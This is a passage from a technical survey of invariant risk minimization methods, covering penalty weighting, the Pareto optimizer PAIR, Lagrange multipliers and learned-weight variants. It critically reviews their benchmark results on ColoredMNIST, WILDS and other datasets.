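The original papers tested one environment in which the spurious correlation was reversed, whereas Zhang, Sharma and colleagues averaged over 19 environments. An average can hide reliance on a spurious feature, because the feature helps in some environments and hurts in others. But the gap in IRMv1's accuracy between the best and worst environments was only 4.2 points on ColoredObject and 7.2 points on CifarMnist, compared with gaps of about 86 points for ERM. IRMv1 was therefore already close to invariant, which left the other versions little to correct.

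The evidence from more natural images is weaker still. In the same comparison, the average accuracy on PACS was 69.9% for ERM, 69.3% for Bayesian IRM and 69.5% for Sparse IRM. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize smiling and the spurious feature was hair colour, the three methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

These results suggest checking the held-out penalty before adopting a more complex method. If it is as low as the training penalty, a Bayesian or sparse version is unlikely to help much. If it is much higher and collecting more data is impossible, Bayesian IRM is easier to try because it changes only the penalty and adds little training time. Sparse IRM had the better results in its own paper, but it requires masks throughout the featurizer.

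### Bayesian selection of invariant features

In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, inferring which features in a fixed list have a stable relation to the outcome. Their model computes a posterior over the possible sets of invariant features. They prove that this posterior concentrates on the correct set as data accumulate, and does so faster when the environments differ more. A variational approximation makes the method practical when there are many features.

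In Bayesian IRM, by contrast, the posterior covers the classifier's weights while the network is still learning its features. Wu and colleagues' method does not train a featurizer, so it does not address penalty overfitting in deep networks. It could still be useful after training, for example to choose among the coordinates of a frozen representation. That would work best on examples the featurizer has not seen.

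## Treating training loss and penalties as separate objectives

The Bayesian, sparse and extrapolated methods multiply a penalty by a weight λ, add it to the training loss and minimize the sum. Multi-objective optimization instead keeps the loss and the penalties separate and rebalances them at every training step. Its supporters argue that some good solutions cannot be reached with any fixed weight, and that others require a long search for the right weight.

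### What a fixed weight can reach

Suppose that training could produce only three solutions, with these made-up values:

| Solution | Training loss | Penalty | Loss + 4 × penalty | Loss + 7 × penalty | Loss + 12 × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.660 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.644 |
| C | 0.56 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.560 |

One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each step from A to B to C lowers the penalty but raises the loss. All three are therefore Pareto optimal, and their loss and penalty values form the Pareto front.

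Yet B is not the best solution at any fixed weight λ. Its sum is lower than A's only if λ is above 10, and lower than C's only if λ is below 5. As λ grows, the best solution switches directly from A to C at λ = 7.

On a graph of loss against penalty, the straight line from A to C passes through a loss of 0.476 at B's penalty of 0.012, and B lies above the line, at 0.50. Minimizing a weighted sum can only find points on the lower, convex edge of the front, so no λ selects B. If B had a loss of 0.46 instead, it would lie below the line, and any λ between 5 and 8.3 would select it.

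The ends of the front do not have this problem. Any λ above 7 selects C, and in general a large enough weight gives the lowest-loss solution among those with zero penalty, or one very close to it. If the invariant rule is that solution, a fixed weight is enough in principle. The shape of the front matters when the desired solution has a small positive penalty, like B.

With finite data, the invariant rule can easily have a small nonzero penalty, so a large enough penalty weight λ favors a constant output over it. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise in the two-bit model by changing the flip rate of the invariant bit from 0.25 in all three training environments to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. The constant output then had the lowest training loss of any solution with exactly zero IRMv1 penalty. The rule $0.5X_1$ has a penalty of about 0.00005, so the constant output has a lower objective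 once λ exceeds about 7,000. Intermediate values of λ still gave sensible solutions in this example, so the shape of the Pareto front did not prevent the weighted sum from reaching them.

### An invariant rule that is not on the front

Tuning can't select the invariant rule if another solution dominates it. Kamath and colleagues found that this can happen with IRMv1, and Chen and colleagues illustrate it with the environments (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4). The invariant bit $X_1$ is wrong 10% of the time in both environments, while the spurious bit $X_2$ is wrong 11% of the time in the first and 40% in the second.

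Let the predictor be $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ and the loss half the squared error. Write $a=1-2\alpha=0.8$ for the correlation between $X_1$ and the label, and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$ for the correlation between $X_2$ and the label, which is 0.78 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. The IRMv1 penalty is zero if both environments satisfy

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. Either $w_2=0$, which gives the constant output or the invariant rule $0.8X_1$, or $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, which gives $w_2=\pm0.331$ when substituted back. A rule that clearly uses the spurious bit can therefore have zero IRMv1 penalty. The table compares this rule with the alternatives, using losses averaged over the training environments and an IRMv1 penalty summed over them.

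| Rule | Training loss | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | Loss in test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution, $0.718X_1+0.208X_2$ | 0.162 | 0.00016 | 0.00066 | 0.276 |
| Non-invariant rule, $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$ | 0.169 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.382 |
| Invariant rule, $0.8X_1$ | 0.180 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Constant output 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The non-invariant rule has the same IRMv1 penalty as the invariant rule and a lower loss, so it dominates the invariant rule whatever the value of λ. A larger λ makes the result worse, because it moves the solution from the ERM rule towards one that relies more on $X_2$ and has a higher test loss.

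Adding more environments does not help either. With α fixed, the gradient that IRMv1 squares is a linear function of β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues conclude that two environments are enough to determine which rules have zero penalty. The non-invariant rule still has the lower loss as long as the average flip rate of $X_2$ stays below about 0.29.

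Chen and colleagues also state that the invariant rule remains off the Pareto front if each environment's loss is a separate objective alongside the IRMv1 penalty. The calculation here contradicts this. The non-invariant rule has a higher loss than the invariant rule in the second environment (0.217 versus 0.180), so it dominates the invariant rule only when the two environments' losses are averaged.

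The failure is limited to data with little label noise. With squared loss, the extra solutions exist only if α is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so the original ColoredMNIST, with α = 0.25, is unaffected. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues observed the failure for α below 0.077. The harder ColoredMNIST variant has α = 0.1, so it fails with squared loss but not with logistic loss, which people normally use on it. Poor IRMv1 results on that variant may therefore have other causes, such as difficult optimization.

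The failure also affects confidence more than accuracy, because every rule in the table except the constant output follows the sign of $X_1$. Kamath and colleagues tested for this failure by training 100 real networks with random settings and squared loss. On the original ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. On the variant, the two losses were about equal, whereas under the exact solutions IRMv1 would have had the higher loss. The failure became clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit model.

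### Adding V-REx as a third objective

The V-REx penalty distinguishes the two rules that IRMv1 treats alike. The non-invariant rule has risks of 0.121 and 0.217 in the training environments, and the invariant rule has a risk of 0.180 in both. Chen and colleagues therefore propose IRMX, which has three objectives:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \big(L_{\text{ERM}},\ L_{\text{IRMv1}},\ L_{\text{V-REx}}\big).$$

A solution now dominates the invariant rule only if both its penalties are zero and its loss is lower. In the two-bit model, the only other solution with zero for both penalties is the constant output, which has a higher loss, so the invariant rule is back on the Pareto front.

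Chen and colleagues prove this for every α between 0 and 1, for squared and logistic loss, and for any two training environments with different β. The proof applies to exact risks rather than sample estimates, and only to odd predictors, which reverse their output when both bits are reversed. The informal statement of the proposition omits this second condition. For squared loss, dropping it adds a circle of solutions, but the conclusion still holds because the invariant rule has the lowest loss on that circle.

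The added penalty fixes the problem without a special optimizer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone would be enough in this example, but they keep IRMv1 because the gradient of V-REx shrinks when the environments are similar. A fixed weight also works here. If the training loss is averaged over the environments, a V-REx weight above about 28 gives the invariant rule a lower objective value than both the ERM solution and the non-invariant rule.

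IRMX does not address penalty overfitting. A network that memorizes every training example scores nearly zero on all three objectives, so it dominates the invariant rule on the training data.

### How the PAIR optimizer works

Chen and colleagues' optimizer, Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization (PAIR), takes a preference vector $p$ and searches for a Pareto optimal solution at which the products $p_iL_i$ are all equal. In the three-solution example, a preference of (1, 42) leads to B, where both products are about 0.50. The products are 0.42 and 0.84 at A, and 0.56 and 0 at C. A preference vector can therefore select a solution that no weighted sum selects.

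For the training loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty, the usual preference is $(1, 10^{10}, 10^{12})$. Training has two phases:

1. **Descent phase.** Train with ERM alone for a chosen number of epochs.
2. **Balance phase.** At each step, draw a batch from every environment, compute the three objectives $L_i$ and compute the gradient of each.
3. Multiply each objective by its preference and divide by the total, which gives its share $\hat L_i=p_iL_i/\sum_jp_jL_j$.
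4. Measure how unequal the shares are with $\mu=\sum_i\hat L_i\log(3\hat L_i)$. This is 0 if they are equal and $\ln 3\approx1.10$ if one objective has the entire total.
5. Compute an adjustment direction $g_b$ from the values $p_i(\log(3\hat L_i)-\mu)$. An objective with a large share gets a positive value, so the direction tends to lower it. One with a small share gets a negative value, so the direction may raise it.
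6. Find three nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients agree with $g_b$ as closely as possible. The step must not increase the objective with the largest share. It must also not raise any other objective that conflicts with $g_b$ faster than $g_b$ itself would.
7. Update the network with the weighted gradient and go back to step 2.

Steps 3 to 6 come from EPO, Mahapatra and Rajan's 2020 solver for exact Pareto optimal solutions. Step 6 is a linear program with only three unknowns, so solving it takes little compute.

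The idealized ERM solution on the original ColoredMNIST illustrates the start of the balance phase. Its training loss is 0.354, its IRMv1 penalty 0.0033 and its V-REx penalty 0.0047. Multiplying these by the preferences gives 0.354, 33 million and 4.7 billion. V-REx makes up 99% of the total, and μ is 1.06, close to its maximum. The solver therefore mainly lowers V-REx and allows the training loss to rise, which is necessary to leave the ERM solution.

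A preference of $10^{12}$ sets a target for the penalty. It does not multiply the penalty by $10^{12}$ in the update, since the weights from step 6 add up to 1. At the invariant rule, whose loss is 0.562, equal products would require a V-REx penalty of about $6\times10^{-13}$. With 25,000 images per environment, chance differences between the two measured risks produce a penalty of about $5\times10^{-6}$ there. Because the target is millions of times smaller than this noise, in practice the preference vector makes the solver keep reducing both penalties, with priority for V-REx.

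The weights the solver sets form an automatic penalty schedule. Chen and colleagues plotted them for ColoredMNIST. In the descent phase, all the weight is on the training loss. When the balance phase starts, the penalties receive high weights while the loss keeps a substantial one. As the network approaches the front, most of the weight shifts to the penalties.

Computing a separate gradient for each objective through the whole network takes the most computation. A faster version computes the objectives' weights from the classifier's gradients alone, then uses them to update the network. Chen and colleagues found that this worked at least as well on ColoredMNIST and used it in their later experiments. For two large natural datasets, iWildCam and RxRx1, they also froze the featurizer after the descent phase.

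The solver requires nonnegative objectives, but the unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty from two halves of a batch can be negative. Chen and colleagues suggest either adding a constant to the estimate or multiplying negative estimates by a negative constant, whose size they tune by watching early training. Adding a constant doesn't change the penalty's gradient, but it changes the penalty's share in step 3 and so can change the weights.

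The method has some theoretical support, but this gives little assurance about the default settings. The convergence result assumes full gradients, and small batches bias solvers of this kind. A second theorem gives the number of examples needed when choosing from a finite set of predictors, and this number grows with the square of the largest preference. With a preference of $10^{12}$, losses of at most 1 and 50,000 examples, the theorem cannot guarantee a V-REx penalty below about 0.025. A rule that uses only colour on ColoredMNIST has a penalty of 0.0075, so the guarantee does not exclude it.

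### Results on ColoredMNIST and natural data

Chen and colleagues compared PAIR with fixed weights on both versions of ColoredMNIST. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Test accuracy under shift (%) | Original | Variant (label noise 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMX with a fixed weight | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR, gradients of the whole network | 68.6 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
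| PAIR, gradients of the classifier only | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Oracle | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

PAIR beat IRMv1 by 1.9 points on the original dataset and 6.9 on the variant. But V-REx alone achieved most of that improvement, trailing PAIR by only 0.6 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for every method on validation data from the test distribution, so a practitioner without such data should expect lower scores.

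They then tested PAIR on six WILDS tasks, five of which appeared in the experiments on rich features. The sixth, PovertyMap, involves estimating wealth from satellite images and is scored by a correlation. The last row gives the average rank among nine methods, where lower is better.

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX, fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
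| CivilComments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| iWildCam | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |
| Average rank | 4.50 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 2.17 |

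PAIR had the best average rank, followed by LISA, a data augmentation method, at 2.67. But ranks ignore the size of the differences, many of which are small. PAIR's largest gain over IRMX with fixed weights was 7 points on Camelyon17, where PAIR's own results had a spread of 7 points. On the other five tasks, the gain was at most 1.8 points, or 0.02 in correlation on PovertyMap. ERM did better than PAIR on iWildCam and RxRx1.

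The scores in the IRMv1 column also look unusually low. In the 2023 feature-learning experiments, IRMv1 after ERM pretraining scored slightly higher on RxRx1, iWildCam and Camelyon17 than PAIR did here, while PAIR scored 6.4 points higher on CivilComments and 2.0 points higher on FMoW. The two sets of experiments may differ in other settings, but their IRMv1 results on RxRx1 differ by more than 20 points, which suggests that much of PAIR's apparent advantage on that dataset comes from how the baseline was trained.

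### How much of the gain comes from the optimizer

The first comparison on ColoredMNIST put IRMX at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues added its two penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx, and tuned one shared weight over five values, although the two may need very different weights. They then searched over a separate weight for each penalty, with seven values per weight and six lengths of pretraining (294 combinations). A further search extended the range to 13 values per weight (1,014 combinations). At every length of pretraining, the best fixed weights did no better than PAIR.

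This is good evidence that PAIR saves tuning, but weaker evidence that fixed weights cannot reach the same solutions, because the optimizers also differed. On ColoredMNIST, PAIR used stochastic gradient descent with momentum after pretraining, at a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1. The standard set-up for the other methods was Adam at 0.001, and Adam's relatively large steps may contribute to the drift away from invariant solutions. The experiments lack a control that trains IRMX with fixed weights using PAIR's optimizer and learning rates.

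The drift test with plain stochastic gradient descent comes close to that control. On the variant with 10% label noise, IRMX with fixed weights moved away from the invariant solution, while PAIR stayed there, as did V-REx alone. The test therefore shows an advantage for PAIR over IRMX, but not over the simpler V-REx penalty.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on a small regression problem. The label is $\sin(X_1)+1$, and a second variable $X_2$ is correlated with the label in the training data but has no effect on it. They drew 2,500 examples from each of two environments and plotted the predictions over a wider area. An invariant predictor should ignore $X_2$ wherever the environments' ranges of $X_1$ overlap. IRMv1, V-REx and IRMX with fixed weights partly achieved this when the data came from two rectangles, but failed badly when the data came from two Gaussian distributions.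 PAIR recovered the correct pattern almost perfectly in both cases.

The same experiment shows that the preference vector is also a hyperparameter. Chen and colleagues tried six vectors, from $(1,10^4,10^4)$ to $(1,10^4,10^{16})$, and four gave lower validation losses than the other two. The default of $(1,10^{10},10^{12})$ was not among the six. With the learning rate and pretraining length fixed, performance on ColoredMNIST stayed high over a range of preferences, provided that the penalties' relative preferences were reasonable. They advise giving the highest preference to the penalty that is easiest to reduce, which in IRMX is V-REx. If earlier runs are available, another option is to set the preference somewhat above the observed ratio of loss to penalty.

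Natural data gave a less clear result than the large ColoredMNIST search. On two WILDS tasks, Chen and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 1 and 100 for each penalty:

| Task | Worst fixed weights | Best fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 70.1 ± 2.1 | 74.3 ± 0.5 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| FMoW | 13.1 ± 1.6 | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |

Bad weights greatly reduced performance on FMoW, so a method that avoids them is useful. But PAIR beat the best fixed weights by only about one point on each task. On FMoW, the best combination was an IRMv1 weight of 0.01 and a V-REx weight of 100, a corner of the search grid. On CivilComments, two combinations tied for the best score, and one of them was also at a corner. A wider search could therefore find fixed weights that match PAIR.

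PAIR also keeps the pretraining phase, which moves the network past a region where the penalty can block learning. In the shape-only example, a network close to the constant output has an IRMv1 penalty that grows with the square of its logit. At a preference of $10^{10}$, the scaled penalty exceeds the training loss once the logit reaches about 0.00003. From that point, the solver must not increase the penalty, so the network cannot learn more about shape on this path. Chen and colleagues report that PAIR was less sensitive than IRMv1 to the length of pretraining, but they still searched over it.

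### The dispute over linear weighting

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have debated a similar question for years. They have proposed many specialized optimizers for combining the tasks' gradients, usually reporting that these beat a simple sum of the losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues tested several of these optimizers against the unweighted sum in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022).

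The methods included MGDA, which searches for an update direction that lowers all the losses together, and PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's. The tests covered pairs of overlapping digits, 40 face attributes, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. Every method used the same training code, and in the image tests Kurin and colleagues chose models on validation data before measuring test performance. Many earlier papers had reported validation results instead.

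No special optimizer consistently beat minimizing the sum of the losses, and some were much slower. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the sum on the face attributes. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the sum but more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. The sum needed ordinary regularization, such as dropout, weight decay or early stopping, to match the special optimizers.

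Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimizers work partly as regularizers. MGDA stops wherever some weighted average of the gradients is zero, for example where two tasks have exactly opposite gradients, even though the sum of the losses may still be far from its minimum. Stopping there reduces overfitting much as early stopping does. In an experiment without regularization, the special optimizers delayed overfitting on the face attributes, and minimizing the sum matched them when training stopped earlier.

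They also cite a review by Xin and colleagues from the same year, which argues that an ordinary weighted sum with tuned weights can match these optimizers. That claim is more relevant to invariance penalties, where equal weights are not a serious option because λ often has to be in the hundreds or thousands before the penalty has any effect. A fair comparison for PAIR is therefore a weighted sum with a separate, well-tuned weight for each penalty.

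In a theoretical reply, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu and colleagues proved that for linear multi-task models, a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front when the model is too small to fit every task. They also proved that the missed solutions tend to be the balanced ones. Solution B was a small example of the same problem. The proof shows that the limitation is real, but not how often it matters for a deep network.

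The multi-task results may also transfer poorly to invariance penalties. Without regularization, the simple sum and most of the special optimizers brought the training loss of every face attribute close to its minimum, so the tasks hardly conflicted. But on ColoredMNIST, the invariant rule necessarily has a higher training loss than a rule that uses colour, so a method that stops before the training loss reaches its minimum could do better. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings in which the simple sum does worse, and note that more tuning might have helped some of the methods.

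A search over fixed weights can indicate whether PAIR is worth trying. Each run can be plotted as a point, with its final training loss on one axis and its penalty on the other, both measured on held-out data from the training environments. If the points spread smoothly along a curve, fixed weights already reach the available compromises, and a finer search is simpler than switching to PAIR. If the points form two groups with none in between, even when λ changes by small amounts, the Pareto front may have a section that a weighted sum cannot reach. Unstable training can produce the same pattern, so it is worth repeating the runs near the jump with several random seeds before changing the optimizer.

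## Letting the algorithm set the weight: constraints, multipliers and two-level training

The PAIR optimizer replaces the penalty weight λ with a vector of preferences, which someone still has to choose. Another approach is to decide how large a penalty is acceptable and let training find the weight. The problem then becomes

$$\min_{\Phi}\ L(\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\Phi)\le\varepsilon,$$

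where $L$ is the training loss, $P$ is the invariance penalty and ε is the tolerance. The usual method takes a gradient step on $L+\lambda P$ and then updates the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(P-\varepsilon)\}.$$

The weight λ rises while the penalty exceeds ε and falls once the penalty is below it. Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, unrelated to the dummy multiplier $w$ in IRMv1. The user no longer has to choose a final weight or a schedule for raising it, but must choose the tolerance ε and the multiplier's step size η.

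### A small example

Let $x$ be a network's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose the training loss is $(1-x)^2$, the penalty is $x^2$ and the tolerance is 0.25. The best solution that meets the constraint is $x=0.5$, and the multiplier λ has to be 1 for training to stop there. The run in the table starts from the ERM solution, $x=1$, and uses a step size of 0.1 for the network and 2 for the multiplier.

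| Step | Reliance $x$ | Penalty | λ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The multiplier λ overshoots to almost twice the correct value because it keeps rising until the network satisfies the constraint. It then falls below the correct value, and the swings gradually shrink. A multiplier step of 0.5 or less avoids the swings near the solution, but with a very small step λ takes a long time to rise.

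The method goes wrong if ε is set below the penalty that label noise produces. On the original ColoredMNIST, wrong labels make the gradient vary between examples, so the invariant rule has an average IRMv1 penalty of about 0.00044 on a batch with 512 images per environment. With ε at 0.0001, the invariant rule violates the constraint, and λ keeps rising. The constant output satisfies the constraint, so the network may eventually collapse to it. λ then falls, but only about a third as fast as it rose, and in the shape-only example the barrier around zero remains until λ drops to about 16.

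The ERM solution has a penalty of 0.0033, which leaves a narrow range for ε at this batch size. Larger batches widen this range, and the unbiased estimate from two halves of a batch removes the noise on average. A constraint doesn't prevent penalty overfitting, because a network that has memorized its training data meets almost any tolerance.

### When the multiplier cannot settle

A constraint can select solutions that no fixed weight selects. In the earlier example with three solutions, B had a loss of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.012, and no λ made it the best choice. B does solve the constrained problem with ε = 0.012.

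The simple multiplier update still cannot find it. Once the multiplier λ rises above 7, training moves from A to C, whose penalty is zero. λ then falls below 7, and training returns to A, whose penalty is 0.020. If the network is fully trained at each update, the process alternates between A and C forever.

One remedy is to make the weight depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated violations. This is equivalent to adding $\tfrac{k}{2}\max(0,P-\varepsilon)^2$ to the objective. With $k=1{,}500$ and small multiplier steps, λ rises from zero to about 4. B then has the lowest total and meets the constraint exactly, so λ stops changing.

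Engineers use the same idea in PID controllers, which regulate a quantity such as temperature by responding to the accumulated error, the current error and the error's rate of change. *A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* (2026) and *SPPID* (2026) set Lagrange multipliers this way. Both papers treat constrained optimization in general, not invariance penalties. Adding the last two responses can reduce oscillation, but someone has to choose the strength of each.

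### Total variation and a learned weight

Another line of work, which starts from *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024), lets a neural network set λ. Total variation is how much a function changes in total over its domain, so a curve that rises by 3 and then falls by 2 has a total variation of 5. In image restoration, minimizing total variation removes noise while keeping sharp edges.

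Lai and Wang treat the risk as a function of the classifier and assume that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier. Under this assumption, the IRMv1 penalty measures a squared form of total variation. The assumption is strong because it requires the featurizer to be unrelated to the environment, a property that training is supposed to produce.

They propose replacing the squared gradients with absolute values. If $g_e$ is the gradient that IRMv1 squares in environment $e$, the new objective is

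$$\min_{\Phi}\ \operatorname{mean}_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big(\operatorname{mean}_e|g_e|\big)^2 .$$

The argument for this version, TV-ℓ1, is that ordinary total variation favours functions made of flat pieces, and a risk that is flat as a function of the classifier should change little between environments.

In practice, the TV-ℓ1 penalty differs little from the IRMv1 penalty. Both are zero for the same networks, including those that output a constant or have memorized their data. With two equally large environments, the two gradients are equal and opposite at the ERM solution, so the penalties have the same value. They differ when one gradient is larger in magnitude. For example, with gradients of 0.1 and 0, the averaged IRMv1 penalty is 0.005 and the TV-ℓ1 penalty is 0.0025.

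Lai and Wang's experiments show similarly modest gains in classification. In one simulated dataset, the invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, while the spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. Over four test environments, average accuracy was 74.5% with IRMv1 and 75.6% with TV-ℓ1. On CelebA's smile-recognition task, it rose from 82.5% to 83.5%. In predicting house prices, TV-ℓ1 reduced the squared error from 0.82 to 0.44, the same as ERM's.

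The same paper proves that λ generally has to vary with the featurizer if the objective is to equal the risk in the worst possible environment. Rearranging the theorem's equation gives the required weight:

$$\lambda_{\Phi}=\frac{\max_e R^e-\operatorname{mean}_e R^e}{\big(\operatorname{mean}_e|g_e|\big)^2}.$$

The maximum and the means cover every environment that could occur, including those absent from training, so the formula can't be used to calculate λ in practice.

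Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, train a second network to produce the weight. Its input is the full list of the first network's parameters, also written Φ, and its own parameters are Ψ. The method, OOD-TV-IRM, solves

$$\min_{\Phi}\max_{\Psi}\ \Big\{\operatorname{mean}_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\,\big(\operatorname{mean}_e|g_e|\big)^2\Big\}.$$

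Each training step has two parts:

1. Change Φ by gradient descent to lower the whole objective.
2. Change Ψ by gradient ascent to raise it, which means raising λ.

The objective has no tolerance ε and the penalty is never negative, so the second part only pushes the weight λ up. The first part can lower λ, but in an unhelpful way. Because λ depends on Φ, the predictor can reduce the objective by changing its parameters so that the second network outputs a smaller weight.

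Wang and colleagues prove that a solution exists if all parameters are bounded, and note that the largest number a computer can store provides such a bound. At that solution, λ is as large as the second network can make it. A separate theorem guarantees that training converges if the $k$-th step has length $1/k^p$ with $p>1$. Such steps have a finite total length, so the parameters converge whatever the objective is, and the theorem doesn't show that they converge to a good solution.

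The method removes the fixed final weight but adds the second network's architecture and learning rate as settings to choose. It still needs a starting time, since λ began to adapt only at epoch 2,001 in the simulation. The second network can also be very large. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, the second network's first layer connects each of its 32 units to every parameter, which takes about 358 million weights.

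The table gives results for the worst test environment, averaged over ten runs. The Landcover task is to identify land use from satellite measurements, and the Adult task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | IRMv1, fixed λ | IRMv1, learned λ | TV-ℓ1, fixed λ | TV-ℓ1, learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, accuracy (%) | 85.6 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| CelebA, accuracy (%) | 74.1 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
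| Landcover, accuracy (%) | 64.3 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| Adult, accuracy (%) | 80.5 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| House prices, squared error | 0.638 | 0.477 | 0.564 | 0.476 |

The learned weight helped in every row, usually more than the change from squared to absolute gradients. But the baseline results differ between papers, which is a reason for caution. On CelebA, the average accuracy of IRMv1 was 82.5% in the 2024 paper and 76.3% in the 2025 paper. The best new method reached 79.5%, below the 2024 result for IRMv1.

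The simulation results also conflict with the stated set-up. In that set-up, the invariant feature is right 80% of the time, and the spurious feature helps in two of the four test environments exactly as much as it hurts in the other two. No predictor can therefore average more than 80%, but OOD-TV-IRM's reported average is 89.4%, and the baselines also exceed 80%. The experiment probably used a different setting, perhaps an invariant feature that is right 90% of the time.

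Wang and colleagues also tested versions that infer the environments from other variables. On NICO, a collection of photographs taken in different contexts, accuracy on vehicles rose from 71.8% to 78.7% with squared gradients. However, they split each context at random between training and test data, so these figures measure performance in contexts already seen in training.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, propose a successor, ECTR, that partly restores the hand-set weight. It multiplies the learned λ by a factor that changes during training up to a chosen maximum. ECTR also trains a network to give difficult examples more weight within each environment, because averaging gradients can obscure the few examples that contradict the spurious feature. Another new setting limits how far the weights can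 concentrate on a few examples.

In its hardest simulation, ECTR reached 68.4% accuracy on the worst group. That accuracy fell to 60.5% when the penalty ignored the example weights and to 63.0% without the limit on concentration. These comparisons, averaged over three runs, support the reweighting, but they don't test whether learning λ helps, because every version used the learned multiplier.

### Setting several weights by feedback

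A fixed tolerance is hard to choose when a method has many penalties, and validation data from the training environments give little guidance about a new one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *M-HOF-Opt*, therefore let the tolerances change during training. After each epoch, a controller compares every penalty $R$ with its current target $b$ and updates the weight μ:

$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\xi)\,\delta+\xi\,(R-b),\qquad \mu\leftarrow\min\{\mu\,e^{\min(K\delta,\,v)},\ \mu_{\max}\}.$$

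The first formula smooths the error over time. The second raises the weight if the smoothed error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative. Here $K$ sets the strength of the response, $v$ limits how fast the weight can grow and $\mu_{\max}$ limits its size. (The preprint prints a maximum where this formula has a minimum, but describes both limits as upper bounds.)

Multiplying the weight suits invariance penalties better than adding to it. A weight that grows by 10% per epoch increases from 1 to about 14,000 in 100 epochs. If the violation stayed at 0.004, the additive update from the small example would need a step size of about 34,000 to produce the same increase.

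The targets start slightly below the initial penalties, at 99% of them in one published run. The controller lowers the targets to the current penalties whenever every penalty is below its target and the training loss is at its lowest value so far. Eventually the targets become hard to meet and the penalties oscillate around them, so the method keeps the network as it was when the targets were last lowered.

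Sun and colleagues tested this on PACS, training on photographs, paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches. They used DIVA, a network that encodes class and environment information separately and has six loss terms. With fixed or gradually rising weights, accuracy depended strongly on the values chosen. When the controller set the weights, accuracy was more stable across its settings and starting weights. The stability test was harder for the baselines, though, because two of their weights ranged from 1 to 100,001.

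The controller needs almost no extra computation, whereas the full version of PAIR computes a separate gradient for each objective. It replaces the final weights and fixed tolerances with starting weights, a starting target, a smoothing rate, a response strength and two limits.

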